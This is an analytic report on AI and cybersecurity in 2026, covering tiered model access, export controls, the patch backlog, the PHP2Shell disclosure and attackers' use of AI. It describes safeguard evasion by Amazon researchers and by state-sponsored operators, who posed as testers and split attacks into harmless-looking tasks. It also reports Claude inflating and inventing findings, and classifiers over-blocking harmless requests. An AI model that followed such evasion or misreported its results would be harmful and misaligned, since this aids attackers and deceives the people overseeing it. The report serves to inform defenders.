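OpenAI chose a different approach. It released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026 and restricted what the model would do for whom. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May. OpenAI illustrates them with a known flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites:

- An ordinary user who asks for a working exploit gets a refusal, along with an offer of safer help, such as a program that checks whether a website has the flaw.
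- A defender whose identity and work OpenAI has vetted gets the exploit and can use it to test a patch. The model won't run it against a live website.
- A smaller group with GPT-5.5-Cyber can also run it against a live system that they have permission to test.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and doesn't intend it to be much more capable. Defenders therefore have a head start only over attackers who can't get around GPT-5.5's refusals. Withholding a model from the public, as Anthropic did in April, is safer in this respect, but far more defenders can use a public model, including companies too small to be invited to use a withheld one.

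On June 9, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had classifiers that blocked risky cybersecurity requests, and Claude Mythos 5, for a few Glasswing partners, had fewer safeguards. A maintainer and an attacker may ask about a program's flaws in the same words, so a classifier can't distinguish their purposes. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

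### Export controls in June

Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several flaws and write code to exploit one. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

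Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic then found that weaker public models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If this is right, the controls did nothing to keep that ability from attackers, who could get it elsewhere.

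The government's controls took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it. A group of US organizations got it back on June 26, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls this a fragile truce. A new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defense.

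Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

### Government access before release

An executive order of June 2 had already called for a gentler, voluntary framework under which the US government can examine leading models up to 30 days before their release, as Lawfare explains in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order says it does not create a licensing system, but the article argues that, together with the export controls and the request to OpenAI, it amounts to one in practice.

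After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also agreed to take part in a clearinghouse that the order created for government agencies to share information about flaws.

Thirty days may be enough time to discover that a model is dangerous or that its safeguards are weak, but not to repair much software. Even if government experts found flaws on the first day and programmers patched them on the second, a hospital that takes two months to install patches would still be exposed when the model came out. A 30-day preview helps defenders only if the government can use what it learns to postpone or limit the release.

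### Matching access to the user

Moulange's proposal that defenders should get better systems before everyone else is a form of differential access, which means giving people different abilities according to how far the developer trusts them and what their work requires. Glasswing was a crude version, with about 50 organizations inside and everyone else outside. Since October 6, 2026, Anthropic has had three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

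| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Confirming flaws, analyzing malicious software, responding to attacks | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Writing exploits and running authorized test attacks | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users each | None |

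Existing Glasswing members moved to the top level. Independent bug hunters, whom Glasswing had left out, can now apply for the lowest level if they have a government ID and a paid subscription. Applicants must also secure their accounts, because anyone who steals a defender's login gets the defender's abilities. Anthropic also requires background checks for the two higher levels.

Another approach restricts the model's output. Since August, business customers of Claude Security have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model instructions, so they can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, and describes plans to build the model into other companies' security products in the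 same way. That could reach organizations with no security experts to vet. A list of flaws would still help an attacker who uploaded somebody else's code, and a person has to approve and install each patch.

All of these arrangements depend on somebody deciding who counts as a defender, which Buterin hoped to avoid. Anthropic no longer decides alone at the top level, Specialized Access, where it reviews every application with the US government. A foreign power company that wants to test its own grid with the fewest restrictions therefore needs the cooperation of US officials.

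## The 2026 backlog: flaws found faster than they are fixed

Better models helped defenders find far more flaws than people could repair. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 629, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products privately, so outsiders can follow the process only in open-source projects.

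### Where the work piles up

A flaw that Claude finds in an open-source project goes through five stages:

1. Claude flags a candidate, which may or may not be a real flaw.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic sends some reports without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.
3. The maintainers decide whether they agree, then write and test a patch.
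4. They release the patch, with or without a public advisory.
5. Users install it.

Anthropic's figures cover the first four stages. It began publishing them on May 22, six weeks after the launch of Glasswing.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
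| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Most of the backlog has never reached a maintainer. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws to maintainers. That left up to about 4,100 unreported, though some are duplicates or flaws a project would decline to fix. Roughly 28,000 more candidates had been neither reviewed nor reported.

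Anthropic's delay in reporting flaws is partly deliberate. It considers how many reports a project already has before sending more, and in May it said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Sending every report at once would only shift the backlog to volunteers. But withholding a report doesn't make the flaw safer, because other people can find it too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that projects had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them.

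### Six percent, then twelve

As of May, maintainers had patched 6% of the flaws reported to them. Alan Coopersmith, an Oracle engineer who passed the figures on to a security mailing list, explained that "disclosed" in the figures meant reported to the maintainers, not made public (Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

The 6% figure made the maintainers look worse than they were. Most of the reports were only weeks old, and the customary deadline is 90 days. Anthropic also missed some patches, because projects often fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average can include only flaws already patched, so it leaves out those that are taking longer.

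By November the share had doubled to 12%. That figure has the same defect, since new reports kept arriving. A fairer measure is the share of flaws reported by May 22 that have since been patched. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, only 39% of them would have been fixed more than five months later. Some of the 1,596 were probably duplicates that Anthropic has since stopped counting, and the patch count probably still omits some silent patches. Correcting for both would raise the repair rate, but probably not by enough to make it healthy, and the 90-day window can no longer explain most of the delay.

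Patching did not speed up. Garrity reported in September that the dashboard showed 421 patches after its late-August update. That works out to about 100 patches a month from May to August, and the rate was slightly lower from August to November. At 100 a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 flaws they had been told about but not yet fixed.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower ratio, 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, took the 217 from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which lists fewer fixes than Anthropic's dashboard. The two counts should agree more closely. But the 37,966 findings include flaws that nobody had reported to maintainers, so the ratio is an unfair measure of their work. Cornelißen considers part of VulnCheck's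 criticism a misreading.

The criticism of quality is stronger. Anthropic's 94% rate of confirmed findings includes duplicates and flaws that the project won't fix. Where Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When nine in ten flaws are rated that severe, the ratings give a volunteer who can fix only some of them little help in choosing which.

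### What 100,000 CVEs measure

VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the CVEs published in 2026, or about 0.5%. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's total for the year reached 100,222 on November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to people using AI to search code.

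Monthly vulnerability totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) rose from 4,275 in January to 9,756 in July and 17,001 in October. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that by the middle of the year FIRST, an association of security response teams, had raised its forecast for 2026 to about 66,000. Epoch AI's count for the year passed that figure in September.

Individual software makers saw steeper rises. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), an article from Cisco's security research group, Talos, reports that Microsoft published about 100 advisories a month before June, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Linux kernel developers fixed roughly 500 CVEs per release through much of the 6.x series, over 1,000 in version 7.0 and over 1,500 in 7.2 (Tom's Hardware, *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*).

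If twice as many people search for flaws, the number reported rises even when programmers make no more mistakes than before. The rise therefore doesn't mean that software became twice as dangerous in a year. The flaw in the invented X-ray program, for example, had been there all along and got a CVE entry in April only because somebody looked.

The count also depends on who assigns the CVEs. In February 2024 the Linux developers gained the right to assign CVEs to their own flaws, and they began giving them to thousands of bug fixes copied into older versions. Linux's totals jumped, although the kernel was no worse. The change can't explain the rise during 2026, since it was already two years old, but it makes Linux's count hard to compare with that of a company that assigns CVEs only to serious flaws. Other projects release fixes without a CVE.

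The number of exploited flaws is a better measure of danger than the number of reported flaws, and it has grown more slowly. Dontje reports that attackers exploited 3 of Microsoft's 975 September flaws, and that CVEs rose 105% in a year while known exploited flaws rose 37%. The CVE count better measures the workload, because somebody has to read each entry to find out whether it can wait.

### A hundred developers and one

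Mozilla employs people to fix flaws, but the 271 fixes in Firefox 150 still took over 100 developers about two months. That is fewer than three fixes per developer.

radare2 is a free program for taking apart and studying other software. It has over a million lines of code, and one person mainly maintains it, as a hobby. That person, pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, describes signing up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service announced on October 10 that scans open-source projects for free and sends the results privately. Two weeks later, at one in the morning, 372 reports arrived. Each came with an input that triggered the flaw, and pancake found no false alarms among them.

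radare2's own policy is to fix and publish any known flaw within 24 hours. That was out of the question, so pancake asked NowSecure, the security company where pancake works, for a couple of weeks to concentrate on the reports. With several AI models helping, pancake fixed about 200 in four days.

This impressive rate suggests that a single maintainer with AI help can get through a backlog that would once have taken months. But the conditions were unusually good, because pancake is a security professional whose employer allowed two weeks of paid time for the work. A maintainer with an unrelated day job would have had only evenings and weekends.

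The repairs also produced more work. Many of the patches Anthropic supplied stopped the symptom but left the cause, or missed the same mistake in nearby code. Experts found similar faults in AI-written patches from the DARPA contest. Following up one report could lead pancake to four more bugs, and the 372 reports eventually grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a redesign. Each flaw then needed an advisory explaining its effects and identifying the change that had introduced it, and pancake ended up writing a separate program to manage the advisories.

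Large projects have run short of people too. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains Linux's networking code, estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches in one release cycle were low-priority changes prompted by AI. "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote. In November Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at the chip designer Arm, announced he would stop reviewing most patches outside the areas he maintains. AI-generated work had grown from something he saw once a week to half of what he reviewed, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

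### Widening the bottleneck

AI can also write the patches. This seems to be working in at least one part of the Linux kernel, BPF, which lets small programs run safely inside the kernel. Its lead developer, Alexei Starovoitov, says that fixes now arrive faster than new reports. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* describes many of the fixes as AI-written, but adds that Linux is better staffed than most open-source projects. AI-written patches save developers time but give reviewers more work, which was part of the problem for Kicinski and Stoakes, who were short of reviewers.

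Companies that fix their own code patch flaws much faster than open-source maintainers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, business customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A better model can't explain the difference, because the customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, which is weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes it to the companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually need volunteers and a period of coordinated secrecy. The companies' flaws may also have been easier to fix.

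Some software makers have put more patches into each release or released them more often. By May, a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in one month. Faster releases also put pressure on security companies. Microsoft gives Talos and others advance details of the flaws most likely to be attacked, so they can prepare ways to detect the attacks. Talos has had to assign more people to this work because the notices now arrive quickly and often outside the regular schedule.

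With the OSS Scanner, projects no longer have to wait for an outside firm to check each candidate, but, as VulnCheck objects, the maintainers have to do the checking themselves. The burden on them varies a great deal. pancake found no false alarms in 372 reports, while the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The projects may define vulnerabilities differently. For example, maintainers can disagree about whether a crash that happens only when users feed a program their own bad data is a security flaw or a harmless bug.

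Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*), but no volunteer project can hire on that scale.

In August, Anthropic set up the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for organizations that help open-source maintainers. The grants are for patching flaws in widely used projects, for automating scans and repairs in ways that others can copy and, as TNW (2026) reports, for designs that rule out whole classes of attack. But the money comes as credits for using Claude. Credits would have covered some of pancake's costs but not the two weeks of salary, and most projects are short of maintainers' time. Anthropic is also working with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, to help maintainers sort through reports.

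### Installing in a hurry

The last stage, installation, is the hardest to track because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched even if nobody has installed the patch. *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports that many companies still take weeks or months to install one, and that progress since April has been uneven.

When Microsoft published 100 advisories a month, about 200 publicly known flaws were unpatched at any time among customers who took two months to install a patch. At October's rate, there would be about 2,800, a fourteenfold increase in the flaws an attacker can look up. The technicians' work doesn't grow by as much, because no single customer runs every Microsoft product and one update can fix many flaws at once.

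Companies can respond by installing every patch faster or by choosing better which flaws to fix first. Jason Lewkowicz of the consulting firm Accenture told Alspach that about 80% of clients' effort at first went into patching faster, and that about 80% now goes into rethinking the whole approach. For example, a flaw on a server that a firewall already shields can wait, while a lesser one on a machine open to the internet may be urgent. Choosing is risky because AI has become good at combining flaws, so attackers may be able to link several that a company judged too minor to fix.

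Installing faster has its own risk. Suppose that one patch in 1,000 breaks something important. With 100 patches a month, the chance of at least one breakdown is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰

or about 10%. With 1,400 patches it is about 75%, and if technicians also cut their testing short, more than one patch in 1,000 will be bad. The invented hospital spent two months testing for exactly this reason. But waiting had become more dangerous too, and in October critical flaws in the programming language PHP set off a worldwide rush to patch.

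In the week before November 18, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Hendrix and Faler took the outages as a sign that the rush to patch was causing failures, but they did not attribute any of the five to a particular patch. Large systems fail for many reasons, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

### Has the flood peaked?

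Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates* reports that in August Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, called the large number of fixes "the new normal". By November he was more hopeful and took Starovoitov's news about BPF as a sign that Linux "may" be seeing "the tide starting to turn", though he thought most other parts of the kernel hadn't reached that point.

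Epoch AI's totals weakly support this. New CVEs rose by 22% in September and 14% in October, but by only 1% in November, to 17,223. One flat month is little evidence. CVEs are also dated by publication, so the total would level off even if people were finding as many flaws as ever but couldn't process any more of them. Anthropic's thousands of unreported flaws show that there is a limit to how many can be processed.

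According to Dontje, most of the new flaws come from old code in widely used products, and there is only so much of it. Once people have searched that code thoroughly and repaired what they found, a real decline in new flaws should follow.

New code, however, keeps adding flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a body of software contains 10,000 flaws and programmers add 100 more each month. AI finds a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, and maintainers fix them at once. AI then finds 1,000 flaws in the first month and about 350 a month after a year, and the monthly count eventually levels off near 100. If AI also helps programmers write twice as much code with the same density of mistakes, the count levels off near 200 instead. Memory errors in Google's Android were concentrated in recent code, which suggests that new code matters a good deal.

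Dontje proposes building AI checks into software development so that programmers catch new flaws before release. OSS-Fuzz already does this for flaws that fuzzing can find. AI checks would lower the baseline number of flaws in every project that adopted them.

The stock of old flaws may also be larger than one search suggests. Before the OSS Scanner sent its 372 reports, pancake had scanned radare2 with OpenAI's security tools and fixed everything they found. The code had also been fuzzed for years. Each new method found flaws that the earlier ones had missed, so a decline in discoveries may mean only that the current models have found all the flaws they can.

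## The PHP flaws of October 2026, from discovery to patch

PHP is a free programming language that runs on a website's server and builds its pages. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that roughly 70% of the websites whose server language is known use it, including Wikipedia and every WordPress blog. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released emergency patches for two flaws that could let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. Security firms nicknamed the pair PHP2Shell. The developers had known about one of the flaws since 2024, but they didn't know how dangerous it was until researchers using AI models built a working attack.

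### A weakness with no known attack

In 2024 the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays for some of the language's development, organized PHP's first outside security audit in years. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German government body, funded it, and the security firm Quarkslab did the work over two months. The budget was too small to cover everything, so the auditors concentrated on the most critical code, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025).

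A developer working for the Foundation noticed the first signs of the weakness, which the auditors hadn't reported, while fixing a different problem they had found, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The weakness was in the code that manages memory, which nearly every request to a website uses. The developers suspected that an attacker could exploit it but couldn't find a way, and other flaws from the audit were clearly more urgent.

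PHP's security team worked out several possible repairs, but each could break existing websites, give attackers a new way to crash servers, or force many add-on developers to change their code. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on which drawback to accept, so work stopped and restarted over months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and also blames a shortage of developers who understood this part of the code.

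Waiting seems harder to justify now than it was in 2024, when acting would certainly have broken thousands of websites and the attack was only theoretical. That argument for waiting assumes that turning a theory into an attack is slow and expensive.

### Twelve days to a working attack

OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, which helps open-source projects find and fix flaws, paid the security firm Calif to audit PHP. Calif started on July 30, 2026, and on August 11 one of its researchers reported a working attack with the same root cause as the 2024 weakness. OpenAI independently reported that root cause the same day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported it on August 24.

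*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Wiz used the same model along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own. OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious, saying that it had used only generally available models, with no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

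If Calif is right, defenders did not get access to the model before attackers could. An attacker could have used it in the same month, except for any requests that its safeguards refused. The defenders found the flaws first because somebody paid experts to look. The choice of tool may have mattered too. The Foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, and it doesn't credit that scan with revealing the danger.

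### Seventy-one days of secrecy

After Calif's report, everyone at the Foundation who worked on security made the repair their top priority, eventually working through weekends and around the clock. The dates below come from the Foundation, Amazon and *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a log kept by GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the audit began |
|---|---|---|
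| July 30 | Calif begins its audit | 0 |
| August 11 | Calif reports a working attack | 12 |
| August 24 | Wiz reports the same root cause | 25 |
| September 18 | OpenAI reports further ways to attack | 50 |
| October 12 | PHP reserves two CVE numbers | 74 |
| October 17 | Amazon records an attempted exploit | 79 |
| October 20 | The CVE numbers leak | 82 |
| October 21 | PHP releases the patches | 83 |
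| October 26 | The US government adds both flaws to its KEV catalog | 88 |
| October 28 | GreyNoise first sees an attack succeed on one of its test servers | 90 |

The embargo lasted 71 days from Calif's report, well within the customary 90. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that the plan was to get the patch to the largest web hosts before the public release on October 22. Websites at those hosts would then be patched before most attackers had heard of the flaws. Companies that distribute PHP also received the patch early so that their customers could update as soon as it became public. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) adds that AI models can now write exploits for newly disclosed flaws so quickly that the companies involved wanted no gap between disclosure and patch.

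### The attempt that Amazon recorded

Amazon runs a network of honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract attackers and record what they try. Riley (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* that one of them recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on October 17, four days before the patches. More attempts followed in the hours before the patches were released, and they varied enough that Amazon suspected more than one attacker.

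Amazon said it couldn't tell whether any of these attempts would have worked on a real system. A honeypot records what an attacker sends, but it often only imitates a server, so it may not contain the code the exploit targets. Many of the PHP exploits published later worked only on servers with unusual settings. Finding out whether an attempt works requires a decoy that runs a vulnerable version of PHP, with settings like those of real websites, and records whether the attacker's commands run.

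The attempt also doesn't prove that an attacker found the flaws independently. By October 17, researchers, developers and distributors had been sharing the secret for weeks, and one of them could have leaked it or been hacked. The traffic came through a commercial anonymization service, and Amazon didn't know how the sender had got the information. Independent discovery is also plausible, since several teams had managed it in August.

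OpenAI said on the day of the release that, to its knowledge, "frontier AI found these vulnerabilities before attackers did". Amazon's record is consistent with this, because the attempt it describes came 67 days after Calif's report. But an attacker who found the flaws years ago and used them sparingly might have gone unnoticed.

### A day without a patch

On October 20, at about 15:00 UTC, people began sharing the two CVE numbers online. Calif had also mistakenly published a video of its attack, and copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the Foundation believes the video helped others develop exploits faster. The Foundation saw several exploits appear that evening but found none that worked.

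Early the next morning, before the agreed time, the software distributor Chainguard released packages containing the fix. The Foundation complained that any attacker could now study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's requests for comment.

PHP brought its release forward by one day. It could not release the patches immediately because they were not yet packaged for installation, which was partly the job of a volunteer, Ondřej Surý. The patches came out at 13:40 UTC on October 21, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). That was about 22 hours and 40 minutes after the leak began.

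For most of a day, website owners could know they were in danger but had no patch to install. The cybersecurity agencies of the EU and Britain advised organizations to take affected systems offline. Scribner reports that dozens of websites briefly went offline, while Greig reports hundreds. The failed embargo did harm even where nobody attacked, because with an orderly release the owners could have updated as soon as they learned of the flaws.

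### Millions of attempts, few break-ins

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement. It saw tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes afterward, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by the end of the day.

These numbers measure how many attackers were trying, not how many succeeded. Spencer McIntyre of VulnCheck said many of the exploits in circulation were "garbage and nonfunctional" (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). A standard protection in modern operating systems was stopping most of them. The security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks reported successful attacks, then withdrew the reports. Defiant, which protects over 5 million WordPress sites, had confirmed no break-ins by October 22.

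Better evidence came the following week, when a researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys running a vulnerable version of PHP, though he had deliberately made the decoys easy to attack (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). On October 26 CISA, the US agency that maintains the KEV catalog, confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws. It gave federal agencies until that Thursday to install the patches (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*).

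The most serious report concerns a suspected Chinese campaign. According to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026), the security company Dream said that attackers had combined one of the PHP exploits with a Linux flaw to take over firewalls, and had broken into servers affiliated with the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) puts the number of firewalls at 24 and says the campaign had targets in four countries. This account rests on Dream's investigation alone, but the company says it recovered the attackers' tools and logs. A small campaign fits the other evidence, since skilled attackers could adapt an exploit to one type of machine long before anyone could attack websites indiscriminately.

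By the end of October, nobody had reported the mass attacks many people had feared, but most of the vulnerable servers were still exposed. On October 22, the day after the release, the internet-scanning company Censys counted over 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on fixed ones. Some will never get the official patch, because PHP no longer updates versions older than 8.2. VulnCheck and Trail of Bits had each privately bypassed the protection that blocked the public exploits, so attackers could probably do the same eventually.

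### How long should an embargo last?

During an embargo, anyone who has stolen the details or found the flaw independently can attack websites whose owners have no patch and no reason to be on guard. Independent discovery may be more likely than it used to be. In the older records that Herr and colleagues studied, 12.7% of flaws had a second discoverer within a year, but Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported this root cause within 13 days. PHP is an unusually attractive target, so other flaws may not be rediscovered as fast, but attackers have the same reasons as researchers to search PHP.

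Longer embargoes also allow more time for leaks, especially if many organizations know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each organization has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the secret on any given day. If 50 organizations know for 70 days, the chance that nothing leaks is

0.9999^(50 × 70)

or about 70%. If five know from the start and the other 45 learn of it only in the last ten days, the chance rises to about 92%. Telling most organizations late is therefore safer, although it wouldn't have prevented Calif's video, because Calif knew from the beginning.

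Even with a slightly shorter embargo, the release might not have come before the attempt of October 17. If the sender had found the flaws independently, a release on October 16 would have been in time. But if the details leaked from someone preparing the release, an earlier release might have led to an earlier leak.

The case for longer embargoes is that good repairs take time. Even 71 days was not enough for a complete repair. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven more critical flaws on November 19, one of which remained because an October fix was incomplete. Hurrying would also have made the fixes more likely to break websites, a risk that had worried the security team since 2024.

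Large hosts need time to install a patch as well. Whittaker believes that the embargo largely held and probably prevented many break-ins. That is plausible, but the flaws were also hard to exploit, which would have slowed attackers regardless of what the hosts did. Amazon draws a different lesson from the events, arguing that organizations can no longer take 7 or 30 days to repair critical flaws on machines open to the internet and should do so within hours. Few small organizations could do that without hosts that patch for them.

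PHP disclosed another flaw before a patch was ready, unlike the PHP2Shell flaws. On October 23 it warned of an attack that it considered unlikely, and advised users to switch off one setting in the meantime. The patch was due about four weeks later, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. Early disclosure makes sense when changing a setting is enough to protect a website. For the PHP2Shell flaws, PHP said that "updating is the only safe choice", so a warning in August would have left website owners to choose between going offline for weeks and staying exposed.

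The embargo was also much shorter than the delay before it, since developers had noticed the weakness at least 19 months before Calif reported an attack. Halving the embargo would have saved five weeks, whereas choosing a repair in early 2025 could have removed the first flaw more than a year sooner, when models were much worse at building exploits. The repair became urgent after AI was used to prove that the weakness was dangerous, but AI played no part in the disagreement that had delayed it. The security team is now changing its rules so that a majority can choose a repair when its members disagree.

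## What attackers have done with AI, and how long a head start lasts

The researchers who found the PHP flaws used AI models that attackers could use too. Attackers had been using such models for at least a year by then. The best-known case dates from September 2025, seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

That month Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to break into computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. They targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Over ten days, Anthropic closed the accounts it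 found and warned the organizations affected.

The group's operators chose each target. Claude then explored the target's network, looked for flaws, tried to exploit them and sorted through stolen data. A person approved the main steps. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Most of their other tools were free programs that ordinary security testers use.

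Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work, based on the pace and number of its requests. The unit behind that percentage is unclear. In one of Anthropic's illustrations, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Measured in time, the person's share is between about 1% and 14%. But those minutes include the decision to attack, so Claude's share would be much smaller if measured in decisions.

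Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, claiming to have found passwords that didn't work or secrets that were already public. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Many security experts were skeptical of Anthropic's account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Kevin Beaumont criticized the company for publishing none of the digital traces the attackers left, which other defenders could have used to search their own networks and check the account. Dan Tentler, quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, refused to believe that attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could.

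In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen calls the operation advanced automation and says that existing scripts could have saved a similar amount of work. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agrees that the attacks themselves were trivial, but thinks it matters that an AI largely coordinated them.

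Tentler's objection has since weakened, because later models have completed long simulated attacks without help. Beaumont's still holds, because outsiders cannot confirm who the attackers were, how many break-ins succeeded or how much Claude contributed.

Defenders had no head start in this case because anyone could buy Claude Code. Its supplier could still protect them, because it could see the attackers' requests and cut off their access. A supplier can't do this when attackers run a model on their own machines.

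### The method spreads

Ten months after that report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found the same way of working among every kind of attacker the company had investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. Its cases are the most notable ones from December 2025 to August 2026, so they show what attackers can do but not how often they do it.

One was an espionage group linked to Russia that targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognized the group's malicious programs and altered any that were recognized until they went undetected. Normally an attacker has to spend time and money to get around a new detection rule. Anthropic argues that this kind of automation shifts the burden back to defenders, who have to keep writing new rules.

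In other cases, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole companies' data and demanded payment. In one break-in, they used a single stolen developer login to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. They also stole companies' keys to AI services and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. Vetting customers doesn't prevent this, because the account belongs to a legitimate company.

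Anthropic found cyberattacks that used its less restricted models, but none that used Fable or Mythos. A restricted release is supposed to have this result, but the finding is weak evidence that the restrictions worked. Anthropic can't count misuse it failed to detect or see what people do with other companies' models.

### How many attacks involve AI?

Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to make malware or other attack tools. Because the sample includes only attackers Anthropic caught using AI, it can't be used to estimate what share of all attackers use it.

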